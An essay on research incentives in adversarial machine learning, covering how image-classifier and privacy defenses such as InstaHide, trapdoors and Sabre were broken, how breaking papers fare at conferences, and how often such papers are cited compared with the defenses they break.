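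The objection about significance would be more dangerous for a smaller paper. Reviewer 2 valued the result for what it revealed about the standard of published defenses, and breaking one defense reveals little about that. A researcher who broke only one of the thirteen with the same tools would have faced both of Reviewer 3's objections without that answer. The authors' reputations may also have helped. NeurIPS hides authors' names from reviewers, but this paper had been public for months, and two of its authors were among the best-known people in the field.

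### Why defenders gain little by attacking their own work

In his February 2020 essay, Carlini gave three reasons why conferences kept accepting defenses that didn't work. The first was that testing a defense is hard, especially for people without a security background. The second was a shortage of qualified reviewers. He estimated that each recent ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had received 50 to 100 defense papers, so a few were likely to reach only reviewers who could not judge the evaluation. The third was that someone who has spent six months building a defense has no incentive to try seriously to break it, because if they succeed they have nothing to publish: "people don't accept negative results."

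An example with invented numbers shows how strong this incentive could be. Suppose 100 researchers have each finished a new defense, and 20 of the defenses work, but nobody knows which ones. Reviewers accept 30% of the papers whose defenses look strong. When a weak evaluation hides a failure, they notice a third of the time and reject the paper, so a defense that doesn't work still has a 20% chance of acceptance if its evaluation is weak.

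Now suppose all 100 researchers instead attack their own defenses seriously before submitting. The 20 defenses that work come with more convincing tests, so reviewers accept 45% of the papers proposing them. The other 80 researchers learn that their idea failed, and reviewers accept only 2% of papers that report such failures.

| Invented example | Papers accepted after weak tests | Papers accepted after a serious self-attack |
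|---|---|---|
| 20 defenses that work | 6 | 9 |
| 80 defenses that don't work | 16 | 1.6 |
| All 100 | 22 | 10.6 |

The careful researchers do more work and publish about half as many papers as the other group. But 16 of the other group's 22 papers promote defenses that don't work, while the careful researchers' few papers on failed defenses report the failure openly.

With these numbers, conferences would have to raise their acceptance rate for negative results to about 16% to remove this penalty for a serious attack. Alternatively, reviewers would have to catch about 80% of weak evaluations instead of a third.

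The result depends on how likely the defense is to work. If a researcher thinks the chance is above about 55%, a serious attack is the better choice under the same numbers, because a convincing test raises the chance of acceptance by more than the risk of a bad result lowers it. Many authors probably are that confident, so incentives alone can't explain why their tests were weak, and Carlini doesn't claim that they do. He doubts that anyone sets out to do a bad evaluation. He argues that strong attacks take time, nobody requires them, and the best outcome for whoever spends that time is a negative result.

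Carlini's explanation also fits the fact that ten of the thirteen groups did try an adaptive attack, since authors who expect no reward for finding a flaw can easily stop after the first few attacks fail. But lack of skill would produce the same pattern, and the thirteen defenses' failures can't show which mattered more.

Researchers whose defense fails in general could still claim that it works against a more limited attacker, such as one who cannot see the model's parameters. Carlini argued that reviewers discouraged this too. As far as he could tell, researchers could get a defense accepted only by claiming that it worked under every threat model, preferably with very high accuracy. He said that several good papers with narrower claims had never been accepted at a conference, but he didn't name them, so readers can't check whether they had other faults. The modest defense by Taesik Na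 and colleagues, which ICLR accepted in 2018, is a counterexample.

This argument is about researchers who attack their own defenses before publication. Those who break other people's defenses are better placed, because they have a public claim to overturn. An attack that gave the defense's author nothing to publish can become someone else's paper after the defense is published. If Carlini is right, the field leaves much of its testing to outsiders, who start later, don't know the code and have to persuade reviewers that the failure is interesting.

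### Evaluation tools and single breaks

Two of the NeurIPS reviewers compared the thirteen-defense paper with AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen had published at ICML 2020. AutoAttack is a fixed collection of attacks that a researcher can run on a defense without adjusting any settings. It addresses common mistakes in testing, such as changing the image too much or too little at each step, or choosing a poor objective.

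One of its components is the FAB attack, which searches for the smallest change to an input that makes a classifier give a different answer. Croce and Hein designed it so that the user does not have to choose a step size. ICML also accepted their paper on it, *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, in 2020.

Reviewer 3 pointed out that Croce and Hein had also run AutoAttack on published defenses, including at least four of the thirteen. Like Tramèr's group, they had re-tested other people's work, but they also offered a new, named method that other researchers could download and cite. Reviewers can easily see what is new in such a paper, and future defense authors benefit because they can run AutoAttack and report the result.

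Reviewer 3 asked how many of the thirteen defenses needed an attack designed by hand. Tramèr and colleagues replied that one defense, which keeps only the largest values in each layer, still had 19% accuracy under AutoAttack but 0% under their own attack. They had also done better than AutoAttack on at least three others. Five of the thirteen were detectors. The hard part of attacking a detector is choosing the attack's objective, and AutoAttack does not automate that step. AutoAttack also did not apply directly to two more defenses, one of which protected a speech recognizer.

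They also described an easy way to fool AutoAttack. Some of its attacks follow gradients, while others need only the model's outputs. A defender can take a defense that already resists the second kind and add a step that hides the gradient, such as rounding. AutoAttack then fails, although an attacker who knows about the rounding can easily get past it. Tramèr and colleagues considered AutoAttack a strong first test but not a replacement for an adaptive attack. If they were right, AutoAttack, which was published at ICML, automated only part of the work of testing defenses, and the part that still needed human judgment was harder to present as a contribution.

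Other papers also examined how testing goes wrong. *Indicators of Attack Failure*, posted online in June 2021 and published at NeurIPS in 2022, offers tools for spotting faulty tests and is intended as a step towards automating evaluations. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) identified a less obvious way for a model to look more robust than it is. An attack's objective often combines two terms, one for the correct class and one for a competing class. If one term's gradient is much larger than the other's, it can push the search in a poor direction.

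Xingjun Ma, whose ICLR 2018 measure Athalye's group had evaded, led that work. He and his co-authors posted it in June 2020. The journal *Machine Learning* received it in November 2021, accepted it sixteen months later and published it in 2023, according to the dates in *Imbalanced gradients* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2023). That is slow for this field, but journals often take this long, and the dates don't show whether any conference had rejected the paper first.

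Breaks of a single defense were often published only as short papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers without peer review. In *Realtime Screen Recording of Breaking a Defense to Adversarial Examples*, from September 2020, Carlini (2020) described his usual practice as writing a short paper, posting it there, and moving on. He did this again for the defense in the recording, which ACM CCS had accepted for its 2020 conference.

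The defense, by Shawn Shan and colleagues, deliberately plants weaknesses called trapdoors in a network. The trapdoors are meant to attract attacks, so that a detector can recognize the resulting images. Carlini recorded his screen from the moment he first opened the code. He spent about an hour setting up and checking that he could reproduce the published results. He measured the detector by its AUC, the chance that it rates a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random ordinary one. The AUC is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing. After 72 minutes it was 0.40, worse than guessing, and after 142 minutes it was 0.017.

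Carlini used only standard techniques and remarked that breaking defenses is "often a purely mechanical process". He wanted to encourage other people to try it, but the remark also helps explain why such breaks rarely become conference papers. Someone who breaks a defense in an afternoon has little reason to spend months on revisions and rebuttals when a note online is enough to warn people about the defense.

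Carlini's account suggests that he often didn't submit these notes to conferences, so they are poor evidence that conferences reject papers that break defenses. They are better evidence that breaking a defense earns less credit than proposing one. The trapdoor defense counts as a publication at a leading security conference, while the demonstration that it fails is a note and a video.

The same thing happened in 2024 with Sabre, the defense from IEEE S&P with an impossible accuracy figure. According to *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), correcting one line of the published evaluation code raised the attack's success rate to 100%. The defenders added a new component, but Carlini (2024) reported that changing one line defeated the revised defense, and that a one-line change also defeated their next fix. His three breaks again resulted in a short paper and a blog post.

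### InstaHide and the Bell Labs Prize

In late 2020 a prize committee honored a scheme that other researchers had already broken. *InstaHide* (Huang, Song and colleagues, ICML 2020) proposed a way to train a model on private images without revealing them. The scheme is meant to protect training data rather than keep a model's answers correct under attack, but its designers and the researchers who broke it faced much the same incentives as people who propose and break defenses of the second kind.

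InstaHide encodes each private image by first blending it in random proportions with several others, for instance one more private image and two from a large public collection. It then scales the blend's pixel values to between −1 and 1 and flips the sign of each at random. The result looks like noise, but a model can still learn from it. The designers reported about 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with less than 5% extra computation.

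The sign flipping protects less than it appears to. If a pixel of the blend has the value 0.4, InstaHide publishes either 0.4 or −0.4, so anyone can recover the magnitude by ignoring the sign. Only the original sign is lost. *InstaHide Disappointingly Wins Bell Labs Prize, 2nd Place* (Carlini, 2020) points out that publishing the absolute values would have been just as private, but readers would still have seen the cat in Carlini's example.

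Four months after presenting the scheme, the designers released a challenge containing 100 private images, each encoded 50 times. Carlini and his co-authors solved it within about a week. Their main attack trained a neural network to recognize which encodings came from the same private image, then searched for the images that best fit each group. It recovered approximate copies, and Carlini estimated that renting the hardware cost under $20. A second attack exploited the weak random number generator in the designers' code and recovered the images exactly.

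Carlini, Deng and colleagues posted *An Attack on InstaHide* on 10 November 2020. In early December, InstaHide won second place in Nokia's Bell Labs Prize. The award was worth $50,000, and the competition had attracted 208 proposals from 26 countries (Schultz, 2020, *Bell Lab Prize honors Princeton team for method to meld privacy*).

The attack had therefore been public for about a month when the designers received the prize, although the peer-reviewed version came later. Carlini first criticized them for not withdrawing their entry. Two days later he added that they had told the committee about the attack, and that the committee had given the award fully aware of it.

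The designers argued, with some justification, that they had never meant InstaHide to be as secure as the encryption that protects bank transfers, and that they had made the challenge unusually hard for themselves by releasing so many encodings of each image. The attack needs several encodings to compare, so it would not work against someone who encodes each image only once. Carlini replied that they had mentioned these limits only after the scheme failed. He also complained that they had never defined privacy, which made their claim impossible to refute.

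The committee may have been rewarding an ambitious idea instead of a finished product. If so, its standard favored people who propose things. The designers received credit for a goal their scheme had not reached, while the researchers who showed how far it fell short could earn credit only by publishing. In 2013 Carlini had broken kBouncer, a defense for ordinary software that had also won a prize, $200,000 from Microsoft. He says he didn't complain then, partly because Microsoft made the award before the attack existed.

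IEEE S&P, a leading conference, published the attack on InstaHide in 2021, under a title that no longer mentioned the attack. It is unclear whether reviewers asked for the change. *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, by Carlini, Deng and colleagues, presents the break alongside a general theorem that an encoding cannot be private in a strong sense if people can use it to learn two different functions. The theorem applies to all schemes of this kind.

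In *A Fusion-Denoising Attack on InstaHide with Data Augmentation*, a second group, Luo, Xiao and colleagues (2022), showed that a designer could defeat the first attack by adding data augmentation, the image changes developers commonly use to enlarge a training set. They then broke the augmented version too, and the general AI conference AAAI accepted the paper in its main track. These reviewers still saw room for a second break, perhaps because the paper began by showing that the first attack could fail.

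### What ICLR's public record can show

The cases so far are a handful of papers, mostly by well-known researchers. ICLR offers a better test of whether breaking papers are harder to publish, because it makes rejected submissions and their reviews public. Accepted breaking papers are easy to find, and ICLR accepted at least three for its 2022 conference. Rejected ones are still hard to identify, since they may later appear under a new title or never be published elsewhere.

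Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2022) broke four detectors in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*. They found that existing attacks often optimize too much for one goal, such as fooling the classifier, and fail at the other, avoiding the detector. Their attack adjusts the direction of each step so that progress on one goal does not undo progress on the other. It reduced accuracy to 0%, and the detectors flagged none of the attack images. ICLR accepted the paper as a poster.

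*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) examined tools that people use to alter their photographs before posting them online, so that facial recognition models trained on those photographs later fail to recognize the people in them. These tools are a borderline case of a defense because they protect people from a model. The paper's main argument applies to any such tool. Users alter a photograph once, before they post it, and it then has to fool every future model, including models whose developers have studied the alterations.

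In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction*, Chen and colleagues (2021) attacked defenses that keep learning from the inputs they receive after deployment. They also reported that retraining the model with fresh randomness when new inputs arrived made it significantly more robust against the attacks they considered.

Besides breaking defenses, each of the three papers offered a new attack, an argument that applies to a whole class of tools, or a defense that seemed to help. This fits the pattern of the award-winning papers from 2017 and 2018. It doesn't prove that ICLR's reviewers demanded something extra, since good researchers often look for a general lesson anyway, and a rejected paper might have had one too.

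Carlini is also an author of two of the three accepted papers, so their acceptance is weak evidence of how a newcomer would fare. Some plain breaks may be missing from the record because other researchers posted a note instead of submitting a paper, or added a new technique before submitting. The best-documented rejection of a major breaking paper in this field is still the one Carlini and Wagner received from Euro S&P.

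The overall acceptance rate gives a rough idea of how many unsuccessful breaking papers to expect. Paper Copilot, a website that compiles conference statistics, counted 3,422 submissions to ICLR 2022, of which ICLR accepted 1,095, or 32%. If breaking papers did as well as the rest, three acceptances would imply about nine submissions, with about six rejected or withdrawn. Finding twenty unsuccessful ones would support the claim that breaking papers are harder to publish, and finding only one or two would count against it. The count would have to include withdrawn papers, because authors withdrew 23% of that year's submissions before a decision, and those papers had the lowest average scores.

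## Are papers that break defenses cited less than the defenses they break?

Once a paper is accepted, its authors earn much of their further credit through citations. A defense could therefore help its authors' careers even after it fails, if researchers keep citing it more than the paper that broke it. Anyone can check this for a single pair of papers in a few minutes, but nobody seems to have published a count covering many pairs, so the claim that broken defenses are cited more rests mostly on impressions.

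The closest published argument is about machine learning in general. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue that flawed papers remain influential while critiques of them stay obscure, and they propose a conference track for refutations. They admit that some of their observations rest on anecdotes and personal experience, because peer-reviewed evidence about critiques is scarce. They give one figure from adversarial machine learning.

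### A critique with 2% of the citations

In a well-known 2019 paper, "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features", Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued that models are easy to fool partly because they rely on patterns that help predict the right label but that people can't see. Preetum Nakkiran replied in the online journal *Distill* with "Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too", arguing that some adversarial examples have nothing to do with such patterns. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the reply has 2% as many citations as the original.

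The citation gap is large, but it is weak evidence about defenses because Ilyas and colleagues had proposed an explanation of adversarial examples, not a defense that Nakkiran could break. As the "Too" in his title suggests, he was qualifying their account more than overturning it, so a reader who accepted his point could still have good reason to cite their paper.

The percentage is also hard to judge because Schaeffer and colleagues don't give the two citation counts behind it. If the original had 5,000 citations, 2% would be 100, which is good for a short reply. A fairer comparison would be with other short follow-ups to the same paper. If a follow-up that agreed with Ilyas and colleagues also got about 2%, the low figure would have nothing to do with criticism.

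Schaeffer and colleagues chose this example to show that critics who publish outside the big conferences get less attention. *Distill* reviewed its articles, but it was young and small. By their account, the 2% reflects where Nakkiran published at least as much as what he wrote.

### The ICLR 2018 defenses

However, the best citation evidence about an actual breaking paper suggests that such papers can be highly cited. *Obfuscated Gradients* broke most of the ICLR 2018 defenses it examined. Paper Digest, a company that ranks papers by citations in research papers and granted patents, placed it third among all ICML 2018 papers as of March 2026 (*Certificate of Recognition*, 2026). That puts it in roughly the top 0.5% of papers ICML accepted that year.

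The breaking paper's rank at ICML doesn't show whether it is cited more than the defenses it broke, because those appeared at ICLR. Comparing them requires citation counts for the breaking paper and the seven defenses from the same index on the same day. The answer could still depend on whether the breaking paper is compared with each defense or with all seven combined. In an invented example, the defenses have 900, 600, 500, 400, 300, 200 and 100 citations and the breaking paper has 2,000, which is more than any single defense but less than their total of 3,000.

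| Comparison (invented counts) | Breaking paper | Broken defenses | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper by paper | 2,000 | 100 to 900 each | Breaking paper, seven times out of seven |
| Per defense broken | 286 | 429 on average | Defenses |

The paper-by-paper result matters more for a career, since a hiring committee sees one paper with 2,000 citations and doesn't divide them by the seven defenses it broke. Dividing by the number of defenses estimates what one break is worth only if citations grow in proportion to the number broken. That is doubtful here, because much of the paper's use to other researchers comes from its three techniques for recovering gradients and its list of warning signs. The paper might have kept most of its citations if it had introduced the same techniques while breaking only two defenses, and it might have had far fewer if it had broken all seven with familiar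 tools.

The answer also depends on which defenses are compared. In their ICML talk, Athalye and colleagues counted thirteen defense papers at ICLR 2018. They examined nine, and two survived, including Madry's adversarial training. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, names adversarial training as one of two topics that stood out in the machine learning literature. Including Madry's paper among the defenses would probably put them far ahead in citations, but only because researchers cite a defense that works.

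### Notes that break a single defense

*Obfuscated Gradients* is unusual among papers that break defenses because it broke several, introduced new techniques and won a prize. The complaint that such papers are cited less is more plausible for short notes that break one defense. Carlini's publication list includes two of these notes besides those already described.

One case is a paper that won an Outstanding Paper Award at ICML 2022. The paper claimed that dataset condensation, which replaces a training set with a small number of synthetic examples, also protects the privacy of the people in the original data. Strictly, this is a privacy method and not a defense of a model's behavior. Carlini, Vitaly Feldman and Milad Nasr answered that the evidence didn't show an improvement over a naive baseline, and that a standard method gave better accuracy and better protection. Schaeffer and colleagues,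 who use the same case, add that the proof assumed something stronger than the result it was supposed to establish.

The other is AI-Guardian, a defense against adversarial examples published at IEEE S&P in 2023. Carlini found that a model with AI-Guardian was no more robust than one without it. The language model GPT-4 wrote all of the attack code under his direction. His list gives both notes only as preprints.

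| Method broken | Where it appeared | Form of the break | Other reasons to cite the break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | IEEE S&P 2016 | Preprint | Few, since the same authors soon covered it in a fuller paper |
| Trapdoors | ACM CCS 2020 | Short online paper and video | A recording of how an attacker works |
| Dataset condensation | ICML 2022, Outstanding Paper | Preprint | Criticism of a privacy proof |
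| AI-Guardian | IEEE S&P 2023 | Preprint | An early trial of GPT-4 as a research assistant |
| Sabre | IEEE S&P 2024 | Short paper and blog post | A worked example of faulty evaluation code |

In all five cases, the defense was published at a leading conference and the note that broke it was not. A citation count would probably put the defense ahead in most pairs.

Five pairs can't show much, though. If the original and the note were equally likely to be ahead in each pair, the original would lead in all five about 3% of the time and in at least four about 19% of the time, so only a lead in all five would be notable. Even that could mean either that researchers undervalue breaks or that they cite short preprints less than conference papers. The pairs also aren't independent, because Carlini wrote or co-wrote all five notes.

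The attack on InstaHide would make a useful comparison because IEEE S&P published it in 2021 and it includes a general theorem. If it has been cited about as often as InstaHide, while the five notes have been cited less than the defenses they break, then conference publication or the theorem would matter more to citations than whether a paper breaks a defense. It would also help to compare the notes with other short preprints from the same years that don't break anything.

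A successful note may also reduce its own citations, because people have reason to cite a note about AI-Guardian only while they are considering AI-Guardian or something like it. If the note persuades everyone to drop the defense, nobody needs to cite either paper, and a low citation count is then a sign that the note worked.

Some critiques never become papers, so a comparison of citations leaves them out. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a researcher who found that a new training algorithm had been compared with a badly tuned version of the standard one. He said publicly that the field wouldn't value a paper clarifying this, and he never documented the error outside Twitter. A study that looked only at published critiques would therefore overstate how well critics are rewarded.

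### What a citation can mean

Researchers often cite breaking papers for reasons other than interest in the broken defense. Carlini believes that his 2017 paper with Wagner, which defeated defensive distillation, had "a fairly big impact" on how researchers formulate attacks. Some earlier papers had never defined what counted as a small change to an image, or had used what he calls a strange distance function. A researcher who runs the 2017 attack against a new defense cites the paper for its attack and may have no opinion about distillation.

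Carlini and Wagner wrote two papers breaking defensive distillation, but only the longer one introduced new attacks. The difference between the papers' citation counts would give a rough estimate of how many citations the new attacks attracted, separate from citations for the break itself. This estimate would be too high if researchers who wanted to cite only the break chose the longer paper because it was published at a conference.

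Authors' reasons for citing a defense are just as varied. They may be building on it, comparing a new method with it, listing it among earlier work or warning that it failed. In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues tell authors to report earlier defenses at their accuracy under the strongest known attack. If a defense claimed 99% and a later attack reduced it to 80%, they say authors should report 80%, because "The original result is wrong." An author who follows this advice cites the defense while reporting that it is weaker than first claimed, and citation indexes count that citation the same as a favorable one.

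Defense papers can also collect more citations in total while the average breaking paper is cited more, because there are more defense papers. Carlini and colleagues roughly estimated in 2019 that there were ten defense papers for every paper that re-evaluates them. At that ratio, if 100 defenses had 1,000 citations in total and ten re-evaluations had 200, the defenses would have five times as many citations, but the average re-evaluation would have 20 and the average defense 10. Someone who complains that the field pays more attention to defenses and someone who replies that breaking papers are well cited could both be describing these numbers.

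Venue affects the comparison even when both papers passed peer review. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* covers more than 400 papers from three years at six leading venues. About 74% of those from machine learning venues dealt with defense, compared with 40% of those from computer vision venues. People who build defenses are probably the main readers of papers that break them, so a break at ICML would have reached more of them than one at a vision conference. A fair comparison would pair papers from the same venue and year, which is rarely possible because so many breaks are preprints.

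A defense has more time to collect citations than the paper that breaks it, but for several of the best-known breaks the gap was only a few months, and counting citations per year mostly removes the advantage. Fame is harder to correct for. Carlini is an author of most of the breaks described so far, and researchers in this area look out for his papers, so these breaks may be cited more than a newcomer's would be for the same work. Some of the defenders were well known too. A sample of breaks by doctoral students with no famous co-author would address this, if there were enough of them.

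### Whether citations fall after a break

If researchers responded to breaks, a defense should be cited less after it is broken, or at least cited differently. This is hard to check. Researchers broke defensive distillation, InstaHide and the ICLR 2018 defenses within a few months of publication or even sooner, so there are few earlier citations to compare with. Citations to a broken defense would also rise for some years because the field was growing.

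The two ICLR 2018 defenses that survived offer a partial comparison group for the seven that were broken. If citations to the broken defenses grew more slowly than citations to the survivors over the same years, that would suggest that being broken reduced their citations. But with only two survivors, one of them Madry's, the comparison would largely measure the success of adversarial training.

Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that many defenses built on earlier ones that other researchers had since completely broken. It is unclear how common this was. Their guide also mentions RobustML, a website that tracks progress on defenses, so by 2019 authors didn't have to rely only on the literature to find out whether a defense had been broken.

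Schaeffer and colleagues describe errors elsewhere in machine learning that persisted after they were corrected. For example, the paper that introduced Doc2Vec, a method for representing documents as lists of numbers, has nearly 14,000 citations, but its second author has said publicly that the other author's results could not be reproduced. This information was scattered across internet comments until Raff and Farris pieced it together in 2023. Many of the citations are probably from people who used Doc2Vec and found it good enough, since a method can be useful even if its first published results were wrong. This doesn't apply to a defense, because its only purpose is to resist attack.

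Schaeffer and colleagues also describe a formula from a 2020 OpenAI paper on summarization. The formula was meant to calculate exactly how far a model's answers shift when a developer generates several and keeps the best. Other researchers later showed that it gives only a loose upper limit. By then several studies had relied on it, and as far as Schaeffer and colleagues know, nobody has gone back to check whether the correct calculation changes their results. This correction appeared in research papers rather than in scattered comments, but it still seems to have had little effect on the earlier work.

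The strongest evidence comes from outside computing. Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy's *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2021) examines three large projects that repeated published experiments from leading journals in psychology, economics and general science. Papers whose findings did not hold up had on average about 150 more citations than papers whose findings did. The gap did not close after the failures became public, and only 12% of later citations to the failed findings acknowledged the failure. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers apply lower standards when a result is more interesting.

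Their study compares failed papers with successful ones, so it doesn't show whether critics get fewer citations than the people they criticize. It does suggest that a public failure did the original authors very little harm in those sciences. The result might be different in adversarial machine learning, where researchers who propose a new defense routinely compare it with earlier ones and have a practical reason to choose defenses that still work. A failed psychology experiment was also one of many in a large project, whereas a breaking paper usually names the defense prominently, so anyone who looks up the defense is fairly likely to find the breaking paper.

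The 12% figure suggests a way to study citations of broken defenses, which is to count how many of the papers that cite a defense a year or more after the break also cite the breaking paper. Under the rule in Carlini and colleagues' guide, nearly all of those that report the defense's accuracy should cite both. Researchers could then sort a sample of the citations by whether the citing paper builds on the defense, compares against it or warns about it. Defenses from the same conferences that nobody had broken would show how quickly citations normally fade.

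Three of the studies already described would supply a reasonable sample of broken defenses. The broken ICLR 2018 defenses come from seven papers, the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues defeated in 2020 come from thirteen, and the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner evaded in 2017 come from seven. Reading fifty citations to each of these 27 papers, or 1,350 in total, would be enough to tell whether the share of citing authors who mention the break is closer to 12% or to 90%. However, all three studies share Carlini as an author and broke several defenses at once, and breaks recorded only in a short note would need a separate sample.

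## 2016 to 2024: why a few researchers did most of the breaking

Nicholas Carlini co-wrote most of the breaks described so far. In *Why I attack*, Carlini (2024) claimed to have co-written more attacks on adversarial example defenses "than the rest of the community combined". When the podcast host Nathan Labenz later asked whether this was literally true, Carlini answered that the papers he co-wrote had probably broken more defenses than everyone else's combined, but only for image classifiers and only up to about the previous year (Cognitive Revolution, *The Adversarial Mind*, interview transcript).

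If he is right, one researcher and his co-authors did more than half of the breaking in the area where people proposed defenses most often. Poor rewards for breaking defenses could explain this, but so could a shortage of skilled people or the interests of one unusually productive person.

### The count by author

Nobody seems to have published a full count of broken defenses. Carlini's list of publications, which runs to mid-2024, gives each paper's authors and usually the number of defenses it broke. The table below uses that list to count broken defenses against adversarial examples, and adds the 2024 break of Sabre, which the list omits.

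| Breaking paper | Authors | Defenses broken |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation (two papers), 2016–2017 | Carlini, Wagner | 1 |
| MagNet and one other defense, 2017 | Carlini, Wagner | 2 |
| Combinations of weak defenses, 2017 | He, Wei, Chen, Carlini, Song | 3 |
| Ten detection methods, 2017 | Carlini, Wagner | 10 |
| *Obfuscated Gradients*, 2018 | Athalye, Carlini, Wagner | 7 |
| Two defenses from CVPR 2018 | Athalye, Carlini | 2 |
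| *On Adaptive Attacks*, 2020 | Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel, Mądry | 13 |
| Trapdoors, 2020 | Carlini | 1 |
| Four detectors, 2022 | Bryniarski, Hingun, Pachuca, Wang, Carlini | 4 |
| AI-Guardian, 2023 | Carlini | 1 |
| Sabre, 2024 | Carlini | 1 |
| Total | | 45 |

The total is close to Carlini's own count, from May 2024, of over 30 published defenses and another dozen or so unpublished ones. The match is only approximate, because the table treats the ten detectors as separate defenses although they came from seven papers, counts a defense twice if two papers attacked it, and includes partial breaks. For example, the attack on trapdoors defeated the basic version of the defense, and the designers changed the version they published at ACM CCS to resist it.

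David Wagner, who supervised Carlini's doctorate at Berkeley, co-wrote the papers that broke 20 of the 45 defenses. Florian Tramèr led the paper that broke another 13. Carlini therefore broke nearly three quarters of the 45 while working with one of these two researchers.

Much of the concentration comes from a few surveys that broke many defenses at once, and the three largest papers account for 30 of the 45 defenses. Eleven entries in eight years is not an extraordinary output for one researcher, and the breaks would be much less concentrated if another group had written two surveys of the same size. Carlini and his co-authors also broke fewer defenses over time, with 25 from 2016 to 2018, 14 in 2020 and six from 2022 to 2024, although many more people worked on the subject by then.

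Attacks on privacy schemes also had overlapping authors. In 2021 Carlini and five others broke NeuraCrypt, which was meant to let people train models on encoded data without revealing the original data. All five had worked with him on the attack on InstaHide.

### Breaks by other groups

The table can't show Carlini's share of all breaks, because it starts from his own publications. Several other groups broke defenses in the same years. Jonathan Uesato and colleagues published a paper on weak attacks at ICML in 2018. That year Logan Engstrom and Marius Mosbach led separate studies of logit pairing, a defense that trains a model to give similar raw scores to an image and its altered copy. Both groups found it much weaker than its designers had claimed. Some names recur even among these other groups, since Anish Athalye worked with Engstrom and Matthias Hein with Mosbach.

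Francesco Croce and Hein are the biggest exception. When they introduced AutoAttack in 2020, they ran it on dozens of published models, and nearly all had lower robust accuracy than their designers had reported. Whether Carlini's claim holds depends largely on how one counts these results. If a model's robust accuracy falls from 56% to 53%, its designers overstated the figure, but the defense still provides most of the robustness they claimed. Croce and Hein would probably match Carlini's total if every reduction counted as a break, but they would have far fewer if only defenses that lost most of their claimed robustness counted.

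Roland Zimmermann's three co-authors on a 2022 NeurIPS paper, Wieland Brendel, Tramèr and Carlini, had all worked on the study of thirteen defenses, so the paper came largely from the same group. They designed a test for attacks. A researcher slightly modifies the defended network so that every input is guaranteed to have an adversarial example, then runs the defenders' original attack on it. If the attack doesn't find these examples, its failure against the unmodified network is not evidence that the defense works. The original attacks on eleven of thirteen published defenses failed this test, while the stronger attacks that had broken those defenses passed. The paper broke no new defenses, but its test lets researchers find out that an attack is too weak without asking a specialist.

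Researchers outside this group also produced two of the breaks described in the previous sections. Luo and colleagues defeated the strengthened version of InstaHide, and Chen and colleagues attacked defenses that keep learning after deployment.

Counting co-authored papers also overstates how much of the work one person did. Labenz found 21 papers from 2024 on Carlini's Google Scholar page, and Carlini replied that he considered perhaps three his own, meaning he had run the experiments himself. On many of the others he advised students. One example is the ICLR 2025 paper on tools that protect artists' images from AI training, which ML Anthology's *Carlini, Nicholas* credits to Robert Hönig, Javier Rando, Carlini and Tramèr, in that order.

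### The Sabre case

The best record of how much work it takes to break a single defense comes from IEEE S&P 2024. Diallo and Patras (2024) proposed *Sabre*, a defense that filters each input and then reconstructs it to remove whatever an attacker has added. Diallo presented it as effective even against an attacker with full knowledge of the model.

Their results contained two warning signs. Accuracy was more than 60% at a budget of 0.5, where no classifier can exceed about 10%. In another test, the defended model classified 83% of images correctly without an attack and 94% under attack. Diallo and Patras explained that the defense removes noise, which improves accuracy. Carlini replied that in that case an attacker would do better by leaving the images alone. Unaltered images would cause 17 mistakes per 100 and the paper's attack only six, so the attack was too weak to show whether the defense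 worked.

The year before, the conference had accepted a paper with similar problems. That paper reported that an attacker allowed to change each pixel by up to 2.5 succeeded only about 30% of the time. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so an attacker allowed to change each pixel by 1 can already replace any picture with any other.

Carlini broke Sabre by changing one line of its published test code. The code used Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, the method from the attacks on the ICLR 2018 defenses, which replaces a step of the defense with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. This helps only when the real step has no usable gradient. Sabre's step had one, so the approximation gave the attack worse gradients. When Carlini removed it, Sabre's accuracy under attack fell to 0%.

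When Carlini told Diallo and Patras, they replied that their first code release was incomplete and published a new version, which included a rounding step their paper had not described. Rounding hides the gradient, so the attack now needed the approximation, but the test code left it out. Carlini added it with another one-line change and broke the defense again.

Diallo and Patras then told him that the new version also needed adjusting before it would work on CIFAR-10. Over the next six weeks he emailed them six times asking for code or a description of the change, but received neither. He asked the conference's program chairs for help, but after several exchanges he still had nothing to test. On 6 May 2024, two weeks before the conference, he published his account.

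The missing code arrived at the end of May, after the conference. It changed about 300 lines, and Carlini broke it by disabling one of them. He chose not to explain this break on his blog, writing that he was tired of the saga and that there was "nothing new to learn from this third break".

In the interview with Labenz, Carlini estimated that the original attack had taken him "an hour or 2", but the argument over it lasted at least nine weeks. He wrote that security researchers can break work they think is wrong, while researchers in most fields can only complain about it. The Sabre case suggests a limit to that advantage, because defenders can respond to a break by changing the defense. The attacker then has to attack the new version or let readers think the problem is fixed.

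Diallo and Patras had a case too. They released their code, which many researchers don't, and without it Carlini would have needed far longer. They argued that the details missing from the paper were not fundamental to the method and that conference papers have limited space. Carlini accepted that researchers often introduce errors when they tidy code for release. He objected that if the new component mattered to security, the paper should have described it, and if it didn't, the defense was insecure without it. His objection seems right, but most of the public account of the correspondence is his.

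Defenders also have good reason to check claimed breaks, because attackers make mistakes. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* reports an error in a 2024 attack on a defense that combines a model's predictions at several image resolutions. The attack was supposed to change each pixel by at most 8 of the 256 brightness levels, but the error allowed changes up to 20 times as large, enough to turn any picture solid grey. When the attack stayed within the intended limit, the defense kept some of its robustness.

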